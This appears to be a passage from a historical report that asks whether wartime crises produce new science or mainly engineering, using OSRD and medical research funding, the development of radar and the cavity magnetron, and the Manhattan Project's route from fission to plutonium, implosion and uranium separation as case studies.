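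The wartime surge and the later growth probably had different causes. During the war, inventors were responding to contracts, and many must have moved from other work. The later growth suggests that the programme left behind trained people, laboratories and firms that went on inventing after the contracts ended. In communications and electronics, a doubling of a county's OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65% more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s. Gross and Sampat did not find that the growth depended on how many government-funded patents a place produced after the war, although they call this evidence preliminary.

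Most of the later growth came in counties that already patented heavily in these fields before the war. OSRD favoured contractors who could deliver quickly, so it probably picked many places that would have done well anyway. The war seems to have done more to enlarge existing centres of invention, and widen their lead over the rest of the country, than to create new ones.

Some of the displacement is visible in this case. From 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret, and they could not receive a patent or publish the invention while the order was in force. At the height of the war, these orders covered more than half of the patents in some important fields, and as many as 90% in a few. Gross found that affected firms that did not supply the government moved away from patenting in those subjects. Secrecy also prevented firms from selling their inventions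 and made it harder for others to build on them. An account of what OSRD added to American invention should subtract these losses, but nobody has produced a complete account.

### When practical problems lead to new science

Cotton gins and artificial legs show that demand can produce inventions, but they are little evidence of whether it can produce discoveries. The directed-research view describes how an emergency could produce both. Its best-known framework comes from the political scientist Donald Stokes, who was writing about research policy in general, not crises.

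Bush had written that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends". Stokes argued in *Completing the Bush Model* that this confuses two separate questions: whether a scientist is seeking fundamental understanding, and whether practical use guides the work. When the physicist Niels Bohr was working out the structure of the atom, he wanted understanding and had no immediate use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted a commercial electric light and had little interest in why things worked.

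The chemist Louis Pasteur was fully committed to both scientific understanding and practical use, without compromising between them. He studied diseases of silkworms, sheep and chickens, rabies in people, and the spoiling of milk and wine, and in doing so he helped to found microbiology. Stokes called work of this kind "use-inspired basic research".

Technology can also give scientists something new to explain. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, became interested in the surfaces of the company's electronic components. Scientists had never seen such surfaces before engineers produced them. His work on their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave the company valuable patents. If an emergency makes engineers build many unfamiliar devices, scientists may well find more to explain.

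But Stokes's account of Edison suggests why urgency could have the opposite effect. While heating a filament in a vacuum, Edison noticed an electrical effect that physicists later named after him. He wrote it down and went back to his light bulbs. Stokes says that if Edison had stopped to consider its implications, he might have shared the credit for discovering the electron. A scientist with a deadline has the same temptation to note a strange result and move on, especially if the device works anyway. Pasteur's example shows that a practical aim can lead to fundamental knowledge, but he had a whole career to pursue it.

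OSRD's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR), provides a better test, because military needs determined which problems it studied and the work was urgent. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025), Gross and Sampat examined CMR's contracts and about 5.5 million scientific publications from 1930 to 1970. They sorted both by subject, using the US National Library of Medicine's indexing labels, and compared subjects with at least one CMR contract to subjects with none.

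The largest lasting effects were in subjects that few people had studied before 1940. These had grown little before the war, grew very quickly during it, and were still producing 50 to 100% more papers a year in later decades. Well-established subjects also gained, but by 1970 they had returned to their 1940 level.

In the less developed subjects, Gross and Sampat found that basic research rose by 40 to 50% in the long run and clinical research by 25 to 30%. If knowledge flowed only from basic science to medicine, the extra papers should have appeared mainly in clinical journals. The split depends on how one classifies the journals, but basic research grew on every measure they tried.

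CMR's work on blood shows how this could happen. The army needed substitutes for whole blood to treat wounded soldiers, so researchers learned to separate blood into its components. After the war, scientists used the same techniques to study what each component did and how to treat blood disorders.

Gross and Sampat made a similar comparison for the medical problems of the First World War, when the US government had no such research programme. They found little sign that the war by itself drew scientists to those subjects. During the same war, inventors patented artificial limbs at about twice the usual rate. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that demand alone may be enough to produce an invention when people already understand the principles, while new science also needs someone to fund the research.

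Growth in the number of papers is only indirect evidence of discovery. CMR may also have chosen subjects that were about to grow. But Gross and Sampat point out that it took its priorities from the military, and in most areas they found little growth before the war that would explain the later rise. Drug research was an exception because it was already growing. Some of the scientists who joined the new fields must have left others, and those losses would make the funded subjects look better by comparison.

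Much of the additional science appeared after 1945, too late to help in the war. This fits the directed-research view well as an account of the lasting effects of a crisis, but it is less reassuring for a government that needs a discovery to solve its current emergency.

### Where the views part

People who hold the three views often agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it. Scientists had discovered penicillin before the war, for example, but could not yet make it in quantity. Those who hold the existing-science view say the important discovery had been made and the rest was production. Their opponents reply that researchers still had to find more productive strains of mould and the conditions in which they grew best. How complete the science was therefore depends partly on whether "complete" means knowing the effect or knowing enough to make the product.

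People also disagree about how much was discovered during these projects. Almost any large project produces some new measurements, so a list of wartime findings proves little. A more useful test is whether the project would have failed, or taken much longer, without a particular finding. By that test, an unexpected property of a material could matter more than an elegant new theory if it forced engineers to abandon a design. The obvious cases to test are the magnetron in radar and the plutonium in the atomic bomb.

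The views differ most over what happens when a necessary piece of science is missing. Supporters of the existing-science view say the project will stall however much a government spends. Supporters of the crisis-invention view expect talented, well-funded researchers to find a way round the gap. Those who hold the directed-research view say success depends on whether researchers can say what they are looking for and recognise it when they find it.

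The wartime search for malaria drugs shows that researchers can sometimes look for a new drug without fully understanding how it would work. They could do this because they had more than 14,000 compounds to choose from and a way to test the promising ones. Even so, the most useful result during the war was proof that soldiers could safely take Atabrine, a drug that already existed. This kind of search would help much less if researchers lacked an idea and had no list of candidates or no quick way to test them.

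Finally, the existing-science view can be tested only if people judge beforehand whether a technology is ready. If they judge readiness only by the outcome, the view cannot be wrong, because they can say that every success rested on mature science and every failure came too early. Bush and others made such a judgment beforehand when they expected synthesis to be the better route to penicillin, and they were wrong.

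## Radar: an old principle and a wartime device

Radar is a good first case because it combined old physics with a new device. The coastal stations that warned Britain of German bombers in 1940 relied on physics from the 1880s. The cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that made small and precise radar sets possible, first worked in February 1940, less than six months after Britain went to war.

### The principle and the first stations

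A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes from objects in their path. Radio waves travel at a known speed, c, of about 300,000 kilometres per second. If an echo returns after a time t, the object is therefore at a distance

R = ct/2.

An echo that takes a thousandth of a second comes from 150 kilometres away. The antenna also shows roughly which direction it came from.

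The German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s and showed that metal reflects them. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used such reflections to detect ships in fog, but it could not time an echo and he found no buyers. On 12 February 1935 the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt described in a memorandum how Britain might detect aircraft by radio. Two weeks later he and a colleague detected a bomber by picking up radio waves that a BBC transmitter at Daventry sent out and the aircraft reflected.

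By the start of the war, Britain had a line of radar stations called Chain Home along its south and east coasts. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) reports that they could detect an aircraft flying at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away. Their masts were 100 metres high, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original cavity magnetron*. Building all this in four years was a considerable feat of engineering, but it required no new discovery.

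Eight countries developed radar more or less independently between 1934 and 1939, mostly in secret. When British and American officials compared their long-wave sets in September 1940, they found two that worked on the same frequency and had the same main features. Some people had the idea before Watson-Watt wrote his memorandum. The Japanese naval officer Yoji Ito noticed radio reflections from ships and aircraft while studying the upper atmosphere (Mike Diprose, *Transmission Lines*, Defence Electronics History Society, 2017). He applied for a government research grant in March 1932 but did not get it. In France, Henri Gutton proposed a radio detector for obstacles at sea in April 1934. The owners of the liner Normandie asked for one in January 1935, and sea trials began in mid-1935 (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, *The Cavity Magnetron*, 2013).

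So many separate starts in so few years are strong evidence that the necessary knowledge and parts already existed. They are weaker evidence that radar would have come as quickly in peacetime, because most of these countries were rearming and feared the same bombers. The Normandie is an exception, since a shipping company wanted the device for safe navigation. Civilian demand might well have produced a ship's radar within a few years, but it is very unlikely to have paid for Chain Home. Hülsmeyer's failure also shows that a sound principle can go unused for thirty years if nobody wants it badly enough.

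### Why radar needed shorter waves

Chain Home's long waves, 10 to 13 metres, were a serious limitation because the width of a radio beam, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna one metre across gives a beam about 6 degrees wide with 10-centimetre waves. British airborne sets used 1.5-metre waves in 1939 and would have needed an antenna 15 metres across, too large for any fighter to carry, to produce the same beam.

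The airborne sets had small antennas and very broad beams, which also struck the ground. The ground echo drowned out echoes from anything farther away than the aircraft's height, so a night fighter at 10,000 feet could not detect a bomber more than about two miles away. Mark Oliphant, a physicist at the University of Birmingham who joined the secret radar programme in the summer of 1939, recommended developing a valve that could deliver about one kilowatt at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

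Ordinary valves could not do this. In a valve, electrons cross a gap from a heated cathode to an anode, and a third electrode controls the flow. A 10-centimetre wave completes a cycle in a third of a billionth of a second, and an ordinary valve stops working properly if electrons take too much of that cycle to cross. Manufacturers therefore shrank the gap. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes one American valve with gaps of about 0.005 inches, but such tiny parts could handle very little power.

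The American army had run into the same obstacle. Its Signal Corps began experimenting with 9-centimetre waves in 1933 and in 1934 detected a ship half a mile away with a valve that produced about 2.5 watts. By 1936 it had concluded that no available valve of this kind was powerful enough to detect aircraft, and it went back to longer waves. The problem was therefore unusually well defined several years before the war. Engineers knew what wavelength they needed and roughly how much power, but not how to generate that much power at that wavelength.

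### The valve that Randall and Boot built

Soon after the war began, the British Admiralty gave Oliphant's department a contract to develop a transmitting valve for a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Most of the team worked on the klystron, a recent American invention that passes a beam of electrons through hollow metal resonators. But nobody could get enough current into so narrow a beam.

John Randall and Harry Boot arrived back late from a visit to a radar station and got a minor job, testing a type of receiving valve. The tests went badly, and in November 1939 they turned to the transmitter problem. They later wrote that they did so "at the risk of incurring some unpopularity from our fellow workers". Their idea was to combine the klystron's resonators with the shape of an older valve, the magnetron, which could carry a much larger current.

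A magnetron has a cathode down the middle of a hollow anode, and a magnet bends the electrons' paths so that they circle the cathode. Randall and Boot made the anode from a solid block of copper, with six round holes around the central space, each connected to it by a slot. Electrons sweeping past the slots set up electrical oscillations in the holes, much as air blown across the neck of a bottle makes it sound. The size of the holes determines the wavelength. A small loop of wire in one hole draws off the power, and the copper carries away the heat.

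The design of the holes came almost directly from nineteenth-century physics. Randall had picked up a translation of Hertz's *Electric Waves* in a bookshop, and remembered that Hertz had detected radio waves with a ring of wire that had a small gap in it. Stretched lengthwise, that ring becomes a cylinder with a slot. A textbook of 1902 gave the wavelength of such a ring as 7.94 times its diameter, so the two men made their holes 12 millimetres across, which should have given a wavelength of 9.5 centimetres. They switched the valve on on 21 February 1940, and it produced about 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres.

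The size of this improvement depends on the comparison. Ciardiello, in *The Development of the British Cavity Magnetron*, puts the power output at about ten times what Oliphant's klystrons could then deliver. Blanchard and colleagues put it at about a hundred times what had been available at that wavelength, but their own history includes two earlier valves that were about as powerful.

### The magnetrons that came before it

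In Leningrad in 1936–37, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov built a four-cavity magnetron that produced 300 watts at 9 centimetres. By April 1939, ten months before the Birmingham test, Shigeru Nakajima in Japan had an eight-cavity version that produced 500 watts at 10 centimetres, slightly more than the Birmingham magnetron. When Nakajima saw an early British magnetron at the Science Museum in London in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own.

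The magnetron itself was much older. Albert Hull of General Electric in the United States began work on it in 1916, to get round a rival's patent on the standard radio valve. Czech and German researchers found in 1924 that it could generate very short waves, and Kinjiro Okabe in Japan reached a wavelength of 5.6 centimetres a few years later. In 1935 Klaas Posthumus, of the Dutch firm Philips, published the theory of its operation that Randall and Boot later used. Brittain counts at least 12 countries with magnetron research before 1939, much of it aimed at radio communication.

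Historians disagree about whether anyone in Germany worked on cavity magnetrons before the war. Redhead writes that nobody did, but both Diprose and Blanchard and colleagues cite German patent applications for them from 1935 and 1938. A German report of May 1943 also says that the firm Telefunken knew the principle from the Leningrad work. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can patent a design without building a working radar. The Germans were still astonished when they recovered a British magnetron from a crashed bomber in February 1943.

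Randall and Boot almost certainly knew nothing of the Soviet and Japanese valves. The Soviet paper came out in 1940 and the Japanese navy kept its work secret. The two men also had too little time to read everything in print, and later thought this was lucky, since otherwise they would have been "completely confused by the multiplicity of theories".

Their magnetron was therefore an independent invention, though not the first of its kind, and they made it by recombining known parts. It was not a discovery in this report's sense, because the underlying physics was already mature enough for a formula from 1902 to predict the new valve's wavelength to within about 3%.

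Peacetime engineers might not have built the same thing soon. Eric Megaw, the magnetron specialist at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, an English firm unrelated to Hull's employer, explained why in a 1946 review that Ciardiello reprints. Before the war, engineers expected a valve to tune over a wide range of wavelengths at an efficiency of about 50%. A magnetron with a many-segment anode would have tuned over only a narrow range and wasted most of its power, so few people thought it worth pursuing. But a radar set can stay on one wavelength, and a country under threat of bombing will accept some wasted electricity. The emergency changed what counted as a good design, which is good evidence for the view that crises invent technologies.

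### From laboratory to factory

The Birmingham prototype was far from ready for use in an aircraft. It was held together with sealing wax, needed a pump running constantly to maintain its vacuum, and sat in a large electromagnet. Megaw saw it in April 1940 and began to redesign it for short, intense pulses and a small permanent magnet.

His main difficulty was the cathode. Designers before the war had used thin ones, partly because misleading German measurements suggested that thick ones were inefficient. With a thin cathode, dividing the anode into more than four segments brought little benefit, and with so few segments designers had little reason to try a thick cathode. Megaw called this "a kind of vicious circle".

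Gutton's group in Paris had solved the problem by 1939 with a thick cathode coated in metal oxide. Stray electrons striking the coating made it give off more electrons, and the valve worked better, although many engineers had assumed the bombardment would soon ruin the coating. Gutton had promised Megaw samples that summer, but the outbreak of war delayed them. In early May 1940, just before Germany invaded France, Gutton's colleague Maurice Ponte carried two samples to Wembley.

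Combining Birmingham's cavities with the French cathode raised pulse power and working life at least tenfold each. By August Megaw had a valve that gave pulses of about 10 kilowatts, and by September GEC had reached 100 kilowatts. Blanchard and colleagues think high-power microwave radar might have come too late for the war without the foreign contributions. The delay to the French samples is also a small example of war slowing an exchange that had gone well in peacetime.

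Researchers kept learning about the magnetron as they improved it. Early magnetrons tended to jump between wavelengths. At Birmingham, John Sayers measured the different ways the cavities could oscillate together, and found that connecting alternate segments of the anode kept the cavities in step. In one comparison this raised the efficiency from 12% to 55%. His finding was new and useful, and it came from a precise question about a fault, as one would expect on the directed-research view, but it concerned one device and was hardly a new principle of physics.

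### The Tizard mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, had proposed early in 1940 that Britain give its military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with research and production. Churchill approved the plan on 9 August. The resulting mission took one of Megaw's magnetrons across the Atlantic in a black metal box and showed it to American scientists in Washington on 19 September.

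Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the magnetron on 6 October. It gave at least 10 kilowatts, about five times the power of the valves the Americans were planning to use, at more than four times the frequency. The Bell engineers then X-rayed it and found eight cavities where the British drawings showed six, which made them suspect a trick. Megaw, reached by telephone, eventually remembered that he had changed the design without updating the drawings.

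Arthur Samuel, one of the Bell experts at a meeting three days before the test, had applied for a patent in 1934 on a four-cavity magnetron, which may have been the first anyone designed. Bell therefore had the basic idea in its files for nearly six years, but nobody there had turned it into a powerful source of 10-centimetre waves.

The Americans set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that October to develop radar around the new valve. It began with a contract for $455,000 and had about 30 physicists by mid-December. By August 1945 it had a staff of 3,897, and its contracts over the whole war came to about $107 million. Gross and Sampat give a similar figure of $104.5 million for OSRD's radar division, but theirs covers authorisations only from 1943 and includes more than one laboratory. The two sums largely overlap, so adding them would count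 much of the same money twice.

Much larger figures for American radar include the cost of making the equipment. Brittain puts development and production together at more than $2 billion, roughly twenty times what OSRD's radar division authorised, so most of the money went on engineering and scale-up. The first magnetrons needed slow, careful drilling, and GEC used the cylinder of a Colt revolver as a guide for its early copies. Two British firms had produced about 2,000 by the end of 1941. The American company Raytheon later made magnetrons by stacking and brazing thin copper discs punched to shape, and could produce 2,400 magnetrons a day.

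Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the British gift let the Americans start "two years ahead of where we were". This is a useful estimate of what they gained from the exchange, although Stimson had just heard it from an excited colleague. It doesn't measure how much the war sped up American work on microwaves, because the Americans might have worked harder or less hard on them without the war.

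Diprose thinks that without Randall, Britain would probably have got the magnetron much later. Randall nearly went elsewhere, as an offer from Bristol reached him in 1937 just after he had accepted Birmingham's. But Megaw was already designing a different magnetron for 10-centimetre radar when he saw Randall's prototype, and Gutton's valve had produced pulses of a kilowatt at 16 centimetres. A delay of a year or two therefore seems more likely than a very long one, though even that would have mattered a great deal in 1941.

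### When did the crisis begin?

How much of this the crisis caused depends on when one thinks it started.

| Assumed start of the crisis | Chain Home (working by 1939) | Birmingham magnetron (February 1940) | Radiation Laboratory (October 1940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935, when Britain began its radar programme | During the crisis | During the crisis | During the crisis |
| September 1939, when war began in Europe | Before it | During the crisis | During the crisis |
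| December 1941, when the United States entered the war | Before it | Before it | Before it |

The last row is absurd for Britain and misleading even for the United States, where the research effort began in June 1940. If we date a crisis from when a threat changed research, rather than from the declaration of war, Britain's began in about 1935, when the government set up a committee under Tizard on scientific defence against air attack.

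Chain Home counts as a crisis project if the crisis is dated from 1935, and the crisis then gets credit for bringing a known principle into use. If the crisis began in 1939, Chain Home already existed, and the radar used at the most dangerous moment of the crisis, the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, was a peacetime product. The magnetron made no difference to that battle, as Wireless World's *Radar Technique* (1946) points out, and was first tried in an aircraft in March 1941.

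The earlier date also makes it unclear whether the Soviet and Japanese magnetrons count as products of the crisis. The Japanese navy had supported microwave research since 1933, and Alekseev and Malairov received their assignment in 1935. But armed forces also pay for research when there is no crisis, and there is little sign that either group was working urgently. Counting every military laboratory of the 1930s as part of the crisis would make the view that crises invent technologies true almost by definition.

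The underlying science was not a response to the crisis, whichever reasonable start date is used. Hull wanted to avoid a patent, Philips was developing a radio link, and Hertz had died more than forty years earlier. Randall and Boot's magnetron was a wartime invention even on the later date, but engineers in several countries had had the means to make it for some years.

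## The atomic bomb: what was known in 1939 and what the project had to find out

The atomic bomb is a harder case to judge than radar. Physicists had known for about fifty years that metal reflects radio waves when Britain built Chain Home, but they had known about fission for only nine months when Germany invaded Poland. They had learned enough to suspect that a bomb was possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could make one small enough to use. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium, one of the two materials later used in bombs.

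### From fission to the first test

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with less than 1% of a slightly lighter form, uranium-235, which splits much more readily. The two forms behave alike in chemical reactions, so separating them is slow and expensive. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. It is a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium more easily. The Americans pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium.

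The table sorts the main steps into things scientists knew before the war, things they found out during it, and engineering. Most of the dates come from Ord, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* by Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), and an official US Department of Energy history.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 to February 1939 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium; Meitner and Frisch explain the result | Known before the war |
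| March and April 1939 | A French team shows that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction | Known before the war |
| 1 September 1939 | Bohr and Wheeler publish a theory of fission that singles out uranium-235 | Known as the war began |
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Peierls estimate that a bomb could be of practical size | Found during the war |
| 1940 to early 1941 | American teams identify neptunium, then plutonium | Found during the war |
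| December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | Found during the war, and engineering |
| February 1943 | Building starts on a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee; the government begins acquiring land for plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington | Engineering |
| From 1943 | Los Alamos measures properties of fission that a bomb depends on | Found during the war |
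| Summer 1944 | Measurements rule out the planned design for a plutonium bomb | Found during the war |
| July 1944 | Los Alamos reorganises to develop a different design, implosion | Engineering |
| September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor starts, then stops because a by-product absorbs its neutrons | Found during the war, and engineering |
| January 1945 | The largest separation plant at Oak Ridge takes in its first gas | Engineering |
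| 16 July 1945 | First test of a bomb | Engineering |

Some of these labels are debatable. Fermi's reactor in Chicago was a machine, but running it also showed that ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

### What a physicist could read in September 1939

The idea of a nuclear chain reaction was older than the discovery of fission. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a reaction in which each neutron would release more than one other neutron. He kept the idea secret because he saw its military use. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea a year later. Neither knew of a nucleus that would behave this way. After the news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements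 that spring, although Szilard had begged them not to.

Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published their paper on the day Germany invaded Poland. They had found that uranium-235 was the form that split readily, and that an undiscovered element, number 94, should do so too, according to Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable*. A physicist could therefore have worked out the principle of the bomb from published papers by the first day of the war, but would have had little reason to think the bomb practical. An estimate that Francis Perrin had published in Paris in May put the uranium needed at many tons.

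### A small bomb and a new element

In early 1940, Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, and Rudolf Peierls were both refugees from the Nazis at the University of Birmingham. They calculated what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235, concluded that a bomb could be of practical size, and told the British government in a secret memorandum. The work apparently took a few days. They seriously underestimated how much material a bomb would need, but Popp and colleagues judge that the essential physics was correct.

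Frisch later said he had seen no point in keeping quiet, because the idea was "reasonably obvious" and some Germans had very probably had it too. But it was less obvious than he thought. By Ord's account, the American programme did not consider the same approach for two years, until the British explained it, and Popp and colleagues find that nobody in Germany ever produced an equivalent. Two countries with excellent physicists thus missed a step that needed only known physics and a few days' work, which counts against the view that such steps follow automatically once the science is mature.

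A British committee known as MAUD took up the estimate and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its forecast of the explosive force was roughly right, but it greatly underestimated the cost. It put a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. At that stage scientists evidently understood the physics of the bomb much better than they understood how to build a factory to produce the uranium.

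Meanwhile Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had bombarded uranium with neutrons and identified element 93, neptunium. Neptunium decays into element 94, plutonium. Early in 1941 a team led by the chemist Glenn Seaborg isolated plutonium and showed that it splits much as uranium-235 does.

The war only partly explains the discovery of neptunium. Physicists had wanted to make elements heavier than uranium for years, and in 1934 Fermi mistakenly thought he had done it. McMillan and Abelson also published their neptunium result openly, which annoyed colleagues who saw what it might lead to. The discovery therefore looks like a continuation of peacetime research that happened to come during the war.

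The search for plutonium had a clearer military purpose. Between May 1940 and early 1941, physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain each predicted that element 94 should be suitable for a bomb, before anyone had isolated it. They knew what they were looking for and how to recognise it, as the directed-research view requires. The Germans also looked for it, but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount.

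### Was it mostly engineering?

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue strongly that the bomb relied on existing science. They call it a myth that the project was a triumph of nuclear physics, and write that "very little nuclear physics had to be done" during it. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar quotes a similar remark by Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, that the work was "mostly engineering".

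The answer depends largely on when the crisis is taken to begin. Martin and Halina start in 1942, when the Army set up the Manhattan Project, and Jogalekar says physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by that summer. But about three years of intensive basic research in Britain and the United States came before that. If the crisis began in 1939 or 1940, the estimate of a practical bomb and the discovery of plutonium both fall within it.

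The American government paid for some of this research. Gross and Sampat report that the committee Roosevelt created in June 1940, later part of OSRD, first gave contracts to several universities to deepen the basic science of fission. The agency mostly funded applied work, but it made an exception because fission was so new. Nobody yet knew for certain which elements and isotopes would split, or whether ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction. In Web of Stories' *Help from the British, and the 'Christy Gadget'*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that nuclear physics was the determining factor at the beginning.

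Some basic questions were still unanswered when Los Alamos opened in 1943. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics' *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1960), Oppenheimer recalled that nobody had yet measured whether fission under the conditions of a bomb would release enough neutrons, or release them quickly enough. A bad answer to either question could have ruled out a bomb, though not a reactor. Experiments gave favourable answers to both fairly soon. Plutonium was more difficult, and he said that for a long time the metallurgists could not even establish its density.

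These recollections date from fifteen years later, but they fit poorly with Oppenheimer's remark to Congress in 1945 that the wartime work "was not science", unless he meant only that it had revealed no new laws. Such findings are also easy to forget when the results are favourable. A bomb would still have worked if physicists had skipped the neutron measurements, so in hindsight the measurements look like mere confirmation, but they mattered a great deal to a government deciding whether to go on building factories.

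Spending is a poor measure of how much science the project needed. By the end of 1945 the project had cost nearly $1.9 billion, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). About 80% went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, about 4% ($74 million) on Los Alamos, and another 4% on general research and development. Wellerstein argues from these figures that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, which is surely right as a description of where the money and labour went.

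But knowledge can be indispensable even when it costs little to acquire. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent only about $15 million in the three years before September 1942, less than 1% of its wartime total. In those years American scientists discovered plutonium and concluded that a bomb was worth building. Ord warns that costs understate the difficulty of the parts that needed insight, because scientists' salaries were low but few people could do the work. No amount of money could have given a country many more physicists of that quality in six years.

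### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos at first planned to use the gun method, a simple design that fired one piece of material into another, for both uranium and plutonium. Seaborg had warned that plutonium made in a reactor would contain some of a heavier form, plutonium-240, which could start the reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. In the summer of 1944, measurements on plutonium from a test reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed this. On 17 July, project leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

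In 1960 Oppenheimer described this as a sudden discovery and connected it with plutonium from the big reactors at Hanford. The first of those did not start until September 1944, so the Department of Energy's account is more reliable. Seaborg had foreseen the danger, so the finding wasn't a complete surprise either. But the project lacked a measurement, and it could not make one until engineers had built a reactor and produced enough plutonium to test.

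The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze the material from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had been experimenting with it for some time in relative obscurity because his superiors gave it low priority. The mathematician John von Neumann had raised its standing on a visit in late 1943, but it still seemed unlikely to work. According to Oppenheimer, the physicist Isidor Rabi advised people to forget it.

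Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month. Many of the chemists had come to Los Alamos to make plutonium extremely pure, which no longer mattered, so they moved to other problems. In August General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, gave his superiors a new timetable, with a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year if experiments went well. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* shows that he later had to revise his hopes for implosion and based his plans on the uranium bomb instead.

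The first bomb tested, on 16 July 1945, used implosion. The test came one day short of a year after the decision to abandon the plutonium gun. The development of implosion is probably the best evidence in the project for the view that crises invent technologies. Nobody in peacetime would have had much use for an implosion bomb. Without implosion, the plutonium from Hanford would have been useless, so the laboratory's leaders put hundreds of specialists on an idea they had recently neglected.

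Oppenheimer gave some of the credit to open discussion inside the laboratory. He thought implosion "might well have never been solved" if each group had known only its own assignment and not the whole problem. Bush's worry about separated groups of scientists therefore applied less within Los Alamos, however strictly the Army kept secrets from outsiders.

Discovering the problem late may also have helped. Ord suggests that physicists might have dropped plutonium altogether if they had foreseen how hard a plutonium bomb would be to build. By the time they knew, the government had committed to Hanford, where 45,000 people were living in the construction camp that July.

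### Several routes at once

By the autumn of 1941 the main obstacle was producing enough material, and the committee expanded the work into five parallel efforts. Three were methods of separating uranium-235: electromagnets, a gas centrifuge, and gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through a fine barrier. The other two were types of reactor for making plutonium. According to Gross and Sampat, two of the five had failed by early 1943.

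The project saved time by trying the methods at the same time. The centrifuge was an early favourite, and *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. A committee that could fund only one method would probably have started with the centrifuge and spent a year or two finding that it did not work well enough before starting on another.

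Building before the research was finished also saved time, though it could be a large gamble. When Groves chose gaseous diffusion, the method used in one of the plants at Oak Ridge, nobody could yet make the barriers it needed, and developing them took until 1944, according to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford in Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*. The Army built the plant anyway, with a construction force that peaked at more than 19,600 in April 1944. Trouble with the barriers still delayed the first gas until January 1945, but if the Army had waited for a working barrier before starting to build, the plant would probably have opened in about 1946.

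Gaseous diffusion cost $512 million, more than a quarter of the project's total spending, and contributed only in the last months of the war. The government also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water. The uranium route as a whole cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

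In hindsight, paying for both materials hardly changed the date of the first bomb. The Americans tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on 6 August, so either route alone would have produced a bomb that summer. A reader commenting on van Merwijk's online essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022) goes further, calling reactors, plutonium and implosion gambles to speed up a project that uranium would have completed anyway. But nobody could have known which route to cut. In the summer of 1944, when implosion seemed unlikely to work, cutting plutonium would have looked sensible, but it would have left the Americans with one bomb in August 1945 and perhaps a second by the end of the year.

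The waste was also small compared with everything else the United States was buying. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending. In 1944 the United States could afford an expense that would have been extraordinary in 1938, and that was a large part of what the crisis changed.

### The centrifuge that nobody fixed

The gas centrifuge is the project's clearest missed opportunity. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the United States initially led the world in centrifuge design but abandoned the technology while it was still immature. Sources date the abandonment anywhere from 1942 to 1944, perhaps because choosing another method for the main plant and ending centrifuge research were separate decisions.

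After the war, the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, both prisoners in the Soviet Union, found a way to make centrifuges run reliably without new materials or new science. Wellerstein quotes a later article by Kemp, who found that most of the solutions were inventions from around 1900 and that all predated the Manhattan Project. The centrifuge later became far more efficient than the methods the Americans had used.

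Wellerstein's explanation is that the project spread its money over many methods but usually gave each method to one laboratory under one leading scientist. The centrifuge went to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and nobody else was looking for a solution he might miss. A deadline also encourages a team to settle on a basic design too quickly and then try only small changes to it, as Ord says the American and Soviet wartime teams did.

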